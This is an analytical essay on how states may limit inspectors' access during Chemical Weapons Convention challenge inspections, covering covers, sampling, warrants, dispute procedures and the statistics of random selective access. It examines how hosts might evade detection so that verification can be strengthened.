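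The Confidentiality Annex covers how information is handled after an inspection. The OPCW must restrict confidential documents to staff who need them, and it may leave sensitive photographs and plans locked up at the inspected site. Inspectors may not disclose confidential information even after they leave the organisation, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General must investigate if there is enough evidence of a leak and, in serious cases, can lift the culprit's immunity so that the injured state can sue or prosecute.

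The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. The U.S. government defends this rule by arguing that the member states would ultimately have to pay any damages. But if an inspector leaked the design of a stealth aircraft, the government that lost it could sue only the inspector. Punishing the inspector would not make the design secret again, so governments understandably also wanted the right to keep inspectors from seeing such things.

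The observer poses a separate risk. The secrecy agreements cover the OPCW's staff, but the observer represents the accusing government and may contact its embassy throughout the inspection. The inspected state therefore decides how much access the observer gets inside the perimeter. It could show the inspectors a room without admitting the observer, although the team must keep the observer informed of its findings.

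### A locked room

A government refuses an inspection and breaks the treaty if it turns the team away at the airport, but not if it opens every room after putting a few papers away. A government that lets the team in but keeps one room completely closed is harder to classify.

Suppose inspectors are looking for hidden nerve gas shells at an army headquarters and have seen everything except a locked room in the basement. Their escorts say that the room is a cryptographic center, where staff encode and decode secret messages, and that no foreigner may enter.

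The escorts may keep the room locked. The U.S. government reads the Convention as allowing a state to deny access to whole buildings, so a state can presumably deny access to a room. The escorts did not have to say what the room was for, but they must make some effort to show that there are no shells inside. If they make none, the state has broken paragraphs 42 and 49, even if the room is full of code machines. If it is full of shells, the state has also broken paragraph 41 by using national security to hide them.

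The inspectors cannot tell from the corridor what is in the room, so they have to judge the alternatives the escorts offer. Paragraph 50 gives two examples: letting the team look into a closed space from its entrance, and partly removing a cover. The escorts could cover the machines and open the door for a minute. If that would reveal too much, they could let the team measure the outside walls to show that the room is too small for the suspected stockpile. They could also allow wipe samples from the door and the ventilation outlet, though sealed shells might leave no traces there.

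A sensible test of any such offer is whether the result would differ if the suspicion were true. A look through the door passes this test if the covers are too small to hide shells. A general's signed statement fails because a general who was hiding shells would also sign it. The treaty does not state this test, but evidence that fails it probably cannot clarify anything.

Suspicions about plans are harder to answer than suspicions about stocks of weapons. A large stock of shells takes up space and has to be delivered, but plans for using the shells might fit in a single file, and a cryptographic center would be expected to hold secret files. The escorts may be unable to answer an accusation about plans without opening those files. The treaty requires a state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance, but the U.S. government notes that this is not an absolute requirement to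 demonstrate it. A state can therefore meet its obligations to the inspectors and still leave them suspicious.

The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe has simpler rules for places that a state wants to keep closed. According to Greco, escorts may declare a place a "sensitive point" and keep inspectors out, but must then declare whether it holds any weapons limited by the treaty. They may also keep inspectors out of any container less than two metres high, wide or long. These rules are reasonable for tanks and aircraft, which are hard to hide in a small container. Chemical weapons can be small, so a container's size will often not show whether it could hold them, and a declaration alone would do little to answer an accusation of lying.

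The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance Policy Guidance* (2010) forbids commanders to admit inspectors to the nuclear propulsion spaces of warships, because covers could not hide enough there and letting inspectors in would keep the crew from essential monitoring of the propulsion plant. But the guidance also requires the hosts to make every reasonable effort to show that any closed area has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The American military thus counts keeping a compartment permanently closed as managed access, provided that the hosts make this effort. A reactor compartment is probably an easier case than a code room, because everyone knows that a nuclear submarine has a reactor, whereas inspectors cannot tell what is behind an ordinary basement door.

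The treaty does not specify how much a state can close off before it has refused access. A state that admitted the team to the car park but closed every building would surely fall short of "the greatest degree of access". At the imaginary Chamberlain plant, D.I.R.E. was entitled to refuse samples from the suspicious drums, because sampling is negotiable. But it then had to give the team another way to find out what was in them, such as having its own chemists test the contents while the inspectors watched.

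### Search warrants

Paragraph 41 mentions constitutional limits largely because of the United States, where the Fourth Amendment usually requires officials to get a judge's warrant before searching private premises without consent. The U.S. government takes the clause to mean that it would not violate the treaty if its constitutional procedures forced it to limit the inspectors' access. It would still have to offer alternative means of answering the suspicion, since this duty applies whatever the reason for the restriction.

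Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, examined the problem for the US Defense Nuclear Agency while the treaty was still being negotiated. Stockton found no difficulty with the government's own sites, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect the government from searches. Contractors could probably be made to accept inspections as a condition of their contracts. The main problem was other private companies, because challenge inspections are based on suspicion, and that is when the Fourth Amendment's protection is strongest. Stockton warned against requiring warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, because a judge might refuse one and so put the United States in breach of the treaty.

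The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, which contains the 1998 law that carries out the Convention, lets an owner withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law.

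The U.S. government may have difficulty showing probable cause in time. Much of the evidence would come from the accusing government, which must provide "all appropriate information" with its request. The U.S. government reads this as not including sensitive intelligence, so a foreign government might hold back an intercept that would persuade an American judge. The warrant must also list the areas that the inspectors may enter, the documents they may read and the samples they may take. If evidence led them to an unlisted building and the owner objected, the U.S. government might have to go back to court while the 84 hours ran out.

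Under the U.S. Code, an inspection also may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it. This could exclude many of the invoices and overtime sheets that Tucker's experts wanted auditors to check, and the two sides could easily spend hours arguing about what the Convention requires. The Code also forbids sending samples out of the United States for analysis, so a team that ran out of time on site would have to rely on a laboratory in the country it was inspecting.

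The most contentious provision lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. This is very hard to reconcile with the treaty, because paragraph 41 allows a state to protect national security "under managed access", which assumes that an inspection is taking place. The U.S. government's own analysis describes the obligation to permit inspections as unconditional. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, written after both houses of Congress had approved such language but before it became law, said it directly contradicted what the United States had agreed to. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), supporters of the treaty also feared that other countries would adopt similar provisions. A refusal permitted by American law would still break the treaty.

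### Declared facilities

States have less room to bargain at sites they have declared. Many of these sites have a facility agreement, negotiated in advance between the state and the OPCW, that specifies which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see and how they take samples. In a challenge inspection, access within the limits of the agreement must be "unimpeded". If a site has no agreement, the rules for routine inspections apply. Managed access begins only where the team wants more access than a routine inspection allows, for example to offices outside the declared plant.

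A state that has agreed to open a room at a declared plant cannot later close it to inspectors by describing it as a cryptographic center. The state should have raised that concern when it negotiated the agreement.

Sites declared as having developed chemical weapons have no routine inspections on which to base access, so a different rule applies. The state may negotiate access to them, but the U.S. government reads the text as implying that inspectors will normally get full access to the areas related to chemical weapons.

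American warrant law fits badly with these rules because it sets a higher standard for challenge inspections than for routine ones. If a company withholds consent, the government can get a warrant for a routine inspection of its declared plant without any evidence of wrongdoing. If another country then accuses the company of making nerve agents there, the government needs probable cause to get inspectors into the same plant. It is also unclear whether paragraph 41 would excuse the United States if a judge refused the warrant. The U.S. government's analysis mentions the constitutional clause when discussing access beyond the declared perimeter, but not access inside it.

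### When the two sides cannot agree

If the team insists on seeing a room and the state keeps it locked, nobody on site can settle the dispute. The state's representatives may not be free to compromise. Under guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the American host team decides by consensus. If its members disagree, they refer the question up their chains of command, and some questions go to a committee of several government departments in Washington. The inspection period keeps running while they wait, so a slow answer can have much the same effect as a refusal.

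The treaty's general procedure for settling disputes does little to resolve a dispute over access. The Executive Council can offer its good offices, and two governments can take their dispute to the International Court of Justice if both consent. The OPCW cannot be a party to a case there, so the inspectors could not sue for access. According to the U.S. government, neither the Council nor the Conference of the States Parties, in which all member states take part, can impose a solution. Closing this gap would be difficult because members can change Part X only by a formal amendment, which a single opposing vote can block.

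The argument therefore continues in The Hague, based on the inspection report. The team must report its findings and the access it received, and paragraph 59 also requires it to assess how far that access enabled it to do its job. This assessment matters most for a locked room, because the team can explain whether the alternatives it was offered were good enough without having to claim that there were weapons behind the door.

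A preliminary report, due within 72 hours of the team's return to its office, goes to both governments and the Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and may ask the OPCW's staff to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The staff must accept the state's proposals "wherever possible", but have discretion to decide when that is. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection's end. The detailed evidence stays in an appendix at the OPCW, so most governments have to judge the case from a summary.

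The Council then has to "address any concerns" about whether a violation has occurred. This vague phrase is a compromise between some developing countries, which wanted an international body to decide whether a state had broken the treaty, and the United States and others, which wanted each government to decide for itself. The U.S. government concludes that the Council can discuss a violation but has no power to rule on it. The Council can still ask the inspected state to fix the situation by a set date. It could presumably ask the state to open the locked room, though by then the state would have had weeks to empty it.

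If the state ignores such a request, the Conference can suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty on the Council's recommendation. This is probably the most suitable penalty for obstruction, because it requires only doubts about compliance and an unanswered request from the Council. The Conference can also recommend collective measures, including sanctions, but only where prohibited activities may seriously damage the purpose of the treaty, and a refusal of access would be weak evidence of that. Each government decides whether to follow such a recommendation. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

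## Covering, switching off and limiting who may enter

A state can often admit inspectors and still protect its secrets by putting away, covering or switching off whatever is secret. Paragraph 48 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections lists seven ways to limit access: removing papers, covering displays and stores, covering pieces of equipment, logging off computers, restricting what chemical tests may reveal, admitting only individual inspectors, and letting inspectors enter only a share of the rooms or buildings, which they choose themselves. These are examples, so a state may propose other measures. At the briefing before the inspection, it may also point out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation.

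Paragraph 48 gives the state a "right" to take such measures, but Tucker's experts thought the state could use them only if the inspection team agreed. In practice, whether it needs agreement probably depends on the measure. A state can clear desks and cover equipment before the team comes in without anyone's consent, but it cannot make an inspector walk through a building alone. If the team refuses to send one in alone, however, it may not see any of the building.

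### Papers and computers

Clearing papers out of offices is the simplest measure, and Cooper suggests locking them in safes. This protects war plans, codes, formulas and customer lists, while the inspectors can still see the rooms, the equipment and the safe. Inspectors looking for a stock of nerve gas shells lose little, because the shells are too big for a filing cabinet. But if they suspect a firm of buying ingredients for nerve agents, the papers may be the main evidence. Locking up the records would also prevent the auditors whom Tucker's experts wanted on the team from using them to decide where to look next.

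A state that keeps its papers in a safe on the site could show the inspectors a document with the secret lines covered, or let them pick folders and read the headings. Paragraph 50 mentions neither method, but it allows "other methods" of removing doubt. The team could also seal the safe while the two sides negotiate. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) includes adhesive and fibre-optic seals, which can show whether anyone has opened the door.

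Logging off computers hides files and what is on the screens. Turning off "data indicating devices", such as gauges and digital displays, hides readings like the temperature and pressure in a reactor. At a commercial plant these readings may be trade secrets, but they may also help show what the reactor makes. The inspectors can still trace the pipes, note the size of the reactor and see which raw materials are nearby.

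Blank screens may hinder inspectors less than one would expect, because they could not search the computers thoroughly anyway. In 2002, according to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. The state can remove some of the doubt by logging back in. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, another part of the treaty's annex, inspectors may not operate a facility but may ask its staff to carry out particular operations. They could ask an operator to print one week's production record, then compare it with the stock in the tanks. The printout alone would prove little, because the record itself could be false.

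Cooper adds control over what staff say to the measures listed in the treaty. This is easy to overlook, but a proud engineer can reveal more in a minute's conversation than a paper left on a desk would. On routine inspections, the state's representatives attend interviews and may object to irrelevant questions. If the team leader insists that a question is relevant, the state receives it in writing, and the team may record any refusal to answer. The two sides could agree to use the same procedure in a challenge inspection.

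### Covers and the size argument

Shrouding means covering an object or display so that inspectors can see that it is there but cannot see its sensitive features. A sheet or box can hide markings, dials, materials and fine details of shape. Inspectors still learn how many objects are covered, where they are and roughly how big they are, which they would not learn if the state had moved the objects elsewhere.

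In one British rehearsal, at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors waited while staff masked parts of the weapons. Checks on people going in and out of the bunkers made sure they removed nothing. Such checks matter because someone who carries in a folded cover could carry out something else underneath it.

The state does not need to lift a cover that is too small to hide anything relevant to the accusation. Cooper reports that this was the case for every object the British hosts covered at a site that made nuclear weapon components. When the suspected item has a minimum size, inspectors can measure the covered object with a tape measure. An object smaller than that minimum cannot contain the item, so the state can answer the suspicion while revealing only the object's outer dimensions.

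In *Discrimination of Phosgene from Cyanogen Chloride in Recovered Chemical Munitions*, Bucher, Seabury and colleagues (2023) used two filled mock mortar shells, the smaller about 32 centimetres long and 11 across. A cover the size of a large shoebox could hide a shell that size, but a flat cover 10 centimetres high could not.

A militarily useful stockpile needs far more room. The mock shells held about 2.5 kilograms each, so the 100 tons of agent that might be enough for a war between neighbours would fill about 40,000 of them. Even stacked tightly, they would take up about 200 cubic metres, the volume of a room 10 metres long, 8 wide and 2.5 high. No single cover in an ordinary office could hide that much, but 200 covered crates of one cubic metre each could, so inspectors have to add up the volume under all the covers as well as measure each one.

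The size argument fails when the suspected item is small. In Tucker's scenario, the United States accuses D.I.R.E., among other things, of making more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals without declaring it. That much liquid would fit in a coffee cup, and the glassware for making it would fit in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet for handling dangerous substances. Almost any cover big enough for a computer could hide the chemicals, and a much smaller one could hide sample vials or a disk with plans for using chemical weapons. The state then has to find another way to show what is under the cover.

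The state also has to choose between hiding an object's shape and arguing convincingly about its size. A close-fitting sheet over a missile shows its outline. If the outline is secret, the state will want a large box or frame, but the extra space inside could hold something else. So the smallest cover that protects the secret usually raises the least suspicion.

When a cover is large enough to cause doubt, paragraph 50 suggests lifting part of it. If a host says a tall covered object is a radar, raising the bottom of the sheet could show a pedestal and cables where the inspectors feared drums, without revealing the antenna. The host state decides how much to lift, so a dishonest host could arrange in advance for one corner to look innocent. The host could make the test stronger by naming several parts it is willing to uncover and letting the inspectors choose.

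Inspectors looking from the doorway can rule out bulky items such as stacks of shells, but they cannot see inside closed cabinets or behind a partition. The laboratory rooms that D.I.R.E. opened to its inspectors were dimly lit, which would have made a view from the door even less useful.

### Tests that reveal less than a full look

Some covered objects are large enough to be chemical munitions and too secret to uncover even partly. Instruments can help show what a munition contains without anyone opening it. The OPCW has approved X-ray equipment, two kinds of acoustic instrument and several instruments that use neutrons. The OPCW's *List of Newly Procured Equipment and Supplier Details* (2025) includes a new X-ray system.

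An X-ray shows the shapes inside a shell. A liquid filling usually leaves a gap at the top that moves when someone tilts the shell, whereas a solid explosive does not move. An ultrasonic instrument sends a pulse of sound through the casing and detects the echo from the far side. The echo can show whether the filling is liquid, and its travel time helps to identify the liquid, because sound travels at different speeds in different substances. A second acoustic instrument makes the shell vibrate and compares its vibrations with those of shells whose contents are known.

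Neutron instruments come closest to a chemical test. They bombard the shell with neutrons, which pass through the steel and make the atoms inside give off gamma rays. Each element produces gamma rays with particular energies, so a detector outside the shell can identify the elements in the filling. The nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains chlorine and sulphur. Detecting only one of these elements may not be enough to identify a chemical weapon, because some smoke shells also contain phosphorus or chlorine.

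According to Bucher and colleagues, specialists have used one such instrument for more than 30 years to identify suspected chemical munitions. The standard version gets its neutrons from radioactive californium. Most of these neutrons have too little energy to produce a signal from carbon or oxygen, which help identify ordinary explosives and some chemical agents. A version with a neutron generator solves this problem, but it also makes oxygen in the surroundings give off gamma rays, which can mask the signal from the shell.

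Because of this background, phosgene and cyanogen chloride, two old chemical agents, give almost identical readings on the version with the generator. Bucher and colleagues told them apart by detecting a particle that the generator releases along with each neutron and ignoring gamma rays that arrived at the wrong time. Disposal crews need to know which chemical a shell contains so that they can neutralise it safely, but the distinction would matter much less in a challenge inspection, because a secret stock of shells filled with either chemical would violate the treaty.

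Packing is a more practical problem for inspectors. A canvas cover would hardly affect the measurement, but in tests the signal was weaker when mock shells were in a steel container with about six centimetres of mineral packing around them. An honest host who wants a clear result should therefore let the team place the instrument close to the munition, under the cover if necessary.

Each measurement took an hour, plus 20 minutes to record the background. With one instrument, a team could test at most 84 munitions in the 84 hours of a challenge inspection, even if it worked without a break and moving the equipment took no time. That is enough for spot checks at a depot but not for testing every shell.

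Under Tucker's model instructions, inspectors should turn to these instruments if the state refuses to provide samples. The team at Chamberlain had X-ray and neutron equipment and could have asked to use it on the suspicious drums. But a drum at a chemical plant is harder to judge than a shell. Chamberlain made herbicides, some of which contain phosphorus, so finding phosphorus in a drum would not prove that it held nerve agent.

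The same instruments could reveal secrets, because gamma rays from a nuclear warhead carry information about its materials. The OPCW's rules therefore require that equipment, where possible, suppress information unrelated to the inspection and be able to report only whether listed chemicals are present. A state's specialists can study each type of instrument in advance and check at the airport that the team has brought the approved model. Cooper thought such equipment would have made it "rather simple" to show that the British nuclear weapons had no chemical payload. A government might still refuse to let foreigners aim a neutron source at a warhead, for safety as well as secrecy.

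Chemical samples cause a similar conflict, since a full analysis could reveal a company's secret formula. The state may therefore restrict the analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three Schedules or the substances they break down into. The OPCW does this with "blinding" software, which withholds part of the result at one of five levels. According to Tucker, at the strictest level the chemist learns only whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical, not which one, how closely it matched the reference or whether the machine is working properly. A yes-or-no result protects the formula but misses chemical weapons made from agents that are not on the Schedules. At Chamberlain, D.I.R.E. allowed only blinded tests of the outflow from the waste-treatment plant. The tests found no Schedule 1 chemicals, but they could not rule out an unlisted agent, or any agent still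 in the drums. The state can reduce the doubt further by allowing a full analysis in front of its own chemists, so it at least knows what the team has learned. It can also let the team send a sample to outside laboratories, at least two of which must analyse it.

### One inspector at a time

The rules limit the number of inspectors in two ways. Paragraph 2 requires the Director-General to keep the whole team to the minimum necessary for the job. There is no fixed maximum, and a large site may need many people. The imaginary inspection at Chamberlain involved 30 inspectors, whereas earlier trial inspections had used about 10. The inspected state does not decide the number, and once it has been told who is coming, it may not ask the OPCW to remove anyone from the team.

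Paragraph 48 allows the state to admit only individual inspectors to particular parts of the site "in exceptional cases". A state that insisted on this for every building would reduce a team of 30 to one inspector, who could hardly inspect a large site in 84 hours. The measure makes more sense for a single room or workshop where even a short visit could reveal a valuable secret.

Tucker gives the example of a pilot plant, a small production line where a company tries out a new process. One inspector walks through to check for prohibited weapons or activities while the rest of the team stands at the door. This protects the company because only one person sees the equipment, so the inspectors cannot pool what they remember. The company would also have far fewer suspects if the design later leaked.

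A single inspector can establish fairly well that large, recognisable things are absent, such as a stack of shells or a machine for filling them. Working out what the plant makes from the equipment alone is much harder for one person. The inspector may also lack the right training. OPCW teams include chemists, chemical engineers and munitions specialists, and an engineer might miss a metal part that a munitions specialist would recognise as a piece of a bomb.

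Limiting entry to one inspector also makes the findings harder to defend. Tucker's experts expected inspectors to work in groups of two or three, with note-takers documenting what they did, so that the team could later defend its findings before the Executive Council. If a lone inspector reports a suspicious valve and the company denies that it existed, no colleague can confirm the report, and governments have to decide whom to believe. The general rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site let inspectors attach differing observations to a report, but inspectors who stayed outside have no observations of the area to attach.

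The treaty does not say who chooses the individual. At a nuclear weapons site, a sensible compromise would be a chemical weapons expert who knows little about nuclear weapons. The inspectors at the British component site included a nuclear scientist, whom the hosts might well have preferred to exclude. This compromise does not work at a pilot plant, because an inspector needs largely the same knowledge of chemistry to recognise a nerve agent process as a competitor would need to copy the company's new process.

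The state can make up for some of these weaknesses by letting several inspectors with different training enter one after another. Paragraph 48 does not rule this out, and each later inspector could check what the earlier ones reported. The company could also photograph a disputed object at the team's request and give the team a copy. A picture of one valve might reveal much less about the process than another tour, and the inspectors at the door could examine it too.

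## Random selective access and how much it proves

The remaining measure in paragraph 48 is random selective access, in which the state sets a number or percentage of buildings and the inspectors choose which ones to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same principle can apply to "the interior and content of sensitive buildings", so a state may offer access to a share of the rooms in a building or of the crates in a room. The inspectors select buildings "of their choice", so despite the measure's name, they can choose on a hunch instead of at random.

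### How British officials came up with it

Random selective access came out of the British rehearsals, which a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament (1990) described as a two-year programme at government sites. In the early rehearsals, the inspectors had to argue with their hosts for every bit of access. Cooper reports that they were especially frustrated when they finally got into a building and found it empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more access elsewhere, presumably because they wondered why the hosts had bothered to keep them out of an empty building.

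At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could see all the storage bunkers, which stood in an obviously well-guarded area. The hosts offered to open 20% of the bunkers and let the inspectors choose which, instead of negotiating access to each one. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons, and the inspectors waited while staff masked the sensitive features, under the checks already described.

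Cooper thought the offer gave the initiative to the inspectors, who no longer had to argue for access to each bunker, while keeping them from learning what all the bunkers held at the time or how much they could hold. Cooper also argued that because the hosts could not have predicted the inspectors' choice, the offer showed that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons.

The British used the procedure again at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. The hosts considered one building especially sensitive and divided it into about forty zones, whose borders did not always follow the internal walls. When the inspectors asked to enter, the hosts said the work inside ruled out unrestricted access, but offered to let them choose up to 20% of the zones to enter. The hosts used covers extensively inside the zones. They divided some very sensitive zones into sub-zones and offered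 access to a percentage of those. According to Cooper, these limits kept the inspectors from working out the purpose of the building, or the quantities and types of materials in it, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

Random selective access works because the two sides care about different information. The inspectors want to know whether there are chemical weapons anywhere on the site, and finding one nerve gas shell in one room would prove that there are. The hosts mainly want to protect information about the site as a whole, such as how many warheads it holds or how the steps of a process fit together. Inspectors can't learn this from any single room, and the hosts can use covers to protect the secrets inside each one.

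The protection is only partial, because inspectors can extrapolate from a sample. If they opened five of 25 bunkers and found nuclear weapons in three, they would estimate that about 15 bunkers held them, though with such a small sample the estimate could easily be far off. At a site with 500 bunkers, a 20% sample would give them a much better estimate, so the host might want to offer a smaller percentage.

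### The chance of finding something

How well a sample can rule out chemical weapons depends mostly on how many places contain them. Suppose a building has N zones, K of them contain something incriminating, and the inspectors enter n zones chosen at random. C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n zones out of N. The inspectors find nothing if all their choices fall among the N − K innocent zones, which can happen in C(N − K, n) ways. So the chance of missing everything is:

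C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Assume that the British building had exactly 40 zones and the inspectors entered eight. If one zone is incriminating, they have an 80% chance (32/40) of missing it. If two are, they have about a 64% chance (32/40 × 31/39) of missing both. The chance of missing them all falls with each additional incriminating zone.

The table also shows how much suspicion should remain after the inspectors find nothing, assuming that beforehand there was a 50% chance of a violation in that number of zones and a 50% chance of no violation at all.

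| Incriminating zones out of 40 | Chance that eight random choices include at least one | Suspicion left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 92% | 7% |

Auditors of digital records face the same problem. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) apply this formula to audits of datasets whose owners want to keep most of the contents private. They conclude that random audits are effective against widespread manipulation but weak against a handful of bad items. If auditors check a tenth of the items, they have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one bad item when there are fifty, but only a 10% chance when there is one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise predicts that random sampling will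 find violations quickly when they involve many items, which matters for computer racks in data centers.

Letting the inspectors into a few more zones helps them detect a violation that is spread out. If five zones were incriminating, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one if they entered 14 zones instead of eight. If only one zone were incriminating, they would need to enter 36 of the 40 for the same chance of finding it, which would leave the host with very little protection.

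These figures also assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they enter a zone that contains one. If covers, poor lighting or the small size of the object mean they recognise it only half the time, the probability of detection falls from 20% to 10% when they enter one zone, and from 69% to about 42% when they enter five.

The two sides may also agree to use random selective access for exit monitoring. Suppose inspectors search each departing truck with a probability of one in five, and drivers cannot predict whether they will be stopped. A state that can remove a ton of nerve agent in two trips has a 64% chance of getting both trucks out unsearched. If it needs ten trips, the chance falls to about 11%. A state trying to remove 100 tons in 200 trips would almost certainly fail, assuming the inspectors can look properly inside the trucks they stop.

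### Testing Cooper's claim

Cooper wrote that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded the presence of CW related items". That conclusion is about right if a violation would take up ten of the forty zones, but wrong if it could fit into one.

Making chemical weapons on a large scale would probably take up several zones, since a factory needs space for raw materials, reactors, waste treatment and filling. Storing them could take up only one. As calculated earlier, shells holding 100 tons of agent would fit in a single room. A state that expected random selective access could put its whole stockpile in one bunker and would escape detection four times in five. Packing so many shells together might be dangerous, but a government already hiding a chemical arsenal may accept the danger.

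Cooper's argument is stronger as a claim about how governments behave. A host with something to hide might not dare to offer a free choice, so the offer would be evidence of innocence. Whether that is right depends on the stakes. If a government weighs average outcomes, a 20% chance of getting caught deters it only if the harm from getting caught would be more than four times the gain from escaping. Exposure could bring sanctions, lost allies or even an attack, so many governments would probably consider the risk too high. A smaller risk might deter a particularly cautious government.

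*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) makes a similar argument about nuclear warheads hidden among satellites. If inspectors checked a random tenth of the satellites and recognised a warhead 90% of the time, a state hiding five warheads would face a 37% risk of discovery. A clean result would give other states only weak assurance, but Huber thinks the risk "may be fully sufficient to deter". *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a mathematical study of inspectors with limited resources, finds that an inspector who can commit to a randomised strategy can keep the other side from breaking the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left.

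This reasoning applies only partly to challenge inspections, because both works assume that inspections will happen. A government considering a secret chemical arsenal also has to estimate the chance that someone will request an inspection of the right site, and so far nobody has requested a challenge inspection. If it puts that chance at one in ten, its risk of discovery from a single hidden zone is only 2%.

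Once inspectors arrive, a guilty government may also find random selective access attractive. It cannot lawfully send them away, closing the building completely would look suspicious, and opening every room would certainly expose it. Offering access to a random 20% of the rooms gives it an 80% chance of a clean result and makes it look cooperative. The offer that Cooper took as a sign of innocence may therefore also be a guilty host's best remaining option.

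For this reason, inspectors should give the offer little weight and consider instead how many zones the suspected activity would need. They can also ask to choose more zones if the first eight leave them in doubt.

### Choosing again inside a zone

The evidence weakens quickly if inspectors can see only some of the sub-zones in each zone they choose. Cooper does not say what percentage of sub-zones the British hosts offered, but suppose it was again 20% and each of the 40 zones had ten sub-zones. The inspectors would choose eight zones and two sub-zones in each. They would see 16 of the 400 sub-zones, or 4%, and would miss a single hidden item 24 times in 25.

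Even a violation spread over many zones would become hard to find. If ten zones each had one incriminating sub-zone, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 92% to about 34%. The inspectors might enter several of these zones and miss the incriminating sub-zone each time.

The British hosts subdivided only some zones, so the inspectors could see more than 4% of the building overall. But the hosts chose which zones to subdivide, and a dishonest host would hide its weapons in one of those. The inspectors could reduce this problem by asking for a larger share of the sub-zones. If they could choose half, they would have a 10% chance of finding a single hidden item. They could also ask to look across the whole zone from the door before choosing sub-zones, which would at least rule out large uncovered objects.

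### Keeping the draw honest

The formula takes the zones as given, but the host draws them. If five incriminating spots are close together, a dishonest host can draw a single zone around all of them. That reduces K from five to one, and the chance of detection from 69% to 20%. Zones in the British method did not have to follow the walls, so a host using it would have plenty of freedom to do this. Inspectors could ask to draw the borders themselves, or insist that all zones have roughly the same floor area.

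A host could also leave a room off the floor plan. Karamuk and colleagues point out that sampling a list shows the quality of the items on it but not that the list is complete, and the same is true of a floor plan. Inspectors can measure the outside of the building and compare it with the sum of the zones, and a missing storeroom should leave a gap between the two.

The timing of the selection also matters. Karamuk and colleagues' audit scheme requires the owner to finalize the dataset's contents before anyone knows which items the auditors will check. At a physical site, the inspectors have to make sure no one moves anything between the selection and the visit. At the air force station, the staff who went in to mask the weapons already knew which bunkers the inspectors would enter, so the checks on them were essential.

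Inspectors also need to watch the rest of the building. If they announce eight zones and visit them over several hours, the host could move a crate from the last zone on the list to a zone nobody had chosen. If they announce one zone at a time, the host could move the crate into a zone they had already inspected. Door seals would prevent both if the team applied them before announcing its first choice.

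Inspectors should also be wary of second draws. If a host can reject a chosen zone because it is unsafe or the key is missing, a host with only one incriminating zone can avoid detection completely by rejecting that zone whenever it is drawn. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a dishonest owner of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, escapes detection 35% of the time when auditors check a tenth of the items in a single draw. If the owner can secretly make five draws and show the auditors only the one most favorable to it, it escapes 88% of the time. At a real site, the inspectors would at least notice the rejection, and they could guard the zone until it could be opened.

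### The Chamberlain laboratory

Tucker's imaginary inspection at Chamberlain shows how the procedure can go wrong. On the third day, escorts stop the team at the research laboratory, a three-storey building with 15 rooms, and say that confidential work for government agencies rules out free access. The inspectors may enter five rooms, chosen at random by room number. All five are empty and dimly lit, with fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader notices what seems to be a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The escorts refuse, because under the rules of random selective access the inspectors may visit only the rooms drawn.

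The treaty contains no such rule. Under paragraph 48, the inspectors choose, so they could have insisted on picking the rooms themselves instead of agreeing to a draw. D.I.R.E. still had to try to address the suspicion about the rooms not drawn and the high-security area, for example by covering anything secret and letting the team look in from the entrance.

The draw itself proved little. The inspectors entered five of the 15 rooms, so their chance of entering an incriminating one was one in three if there was only one, 57% if there were two, and 74% if there were three. A single room would have been enough to make the Schedule 1 chemicals in the American accusation. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that one room was being used this way should still see a 40% chance after the inspectors found nothing incriminating in five.

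The scenario also leaves open who drew the room numbers. If D.I.R.E. drew them where the inspectors couldn't see, it could have picked five empty rooms, and the result would be worthless. The two sides could avoid this by putting all 15 numbers in a bag and letting an inspector draw five while everyone watched.

Some of Tucker's experts thought random selective access was probably inappropriate here, even though the inspection team had agreed to it. They thought it works best in principle for spaces that look identical from the outside and serve the same basic purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. They also thought it could be useful in nuclear weapons facilities, where access to every room would reveal too much about the manufacturing process. Laboratory rooms can differ a great deal, and drawing room numbers at random ignores those differences. Several experts would have let the inspectors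 walk through the whole building with the doors open and then pick five rooms to inspect in detail.

### When to draw lots and when to choose

The walk would help if it showed that some rooms were more suspicious than others. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, study searches for a single item, such as a container of illegal goods on a ship. Searchers who can choose the order need the fewest checks on average if they start with the most likely place and work down. If all places are equally likely, the order makes no difference. Finding one incriminating room among 15 would then take eight checks on average.

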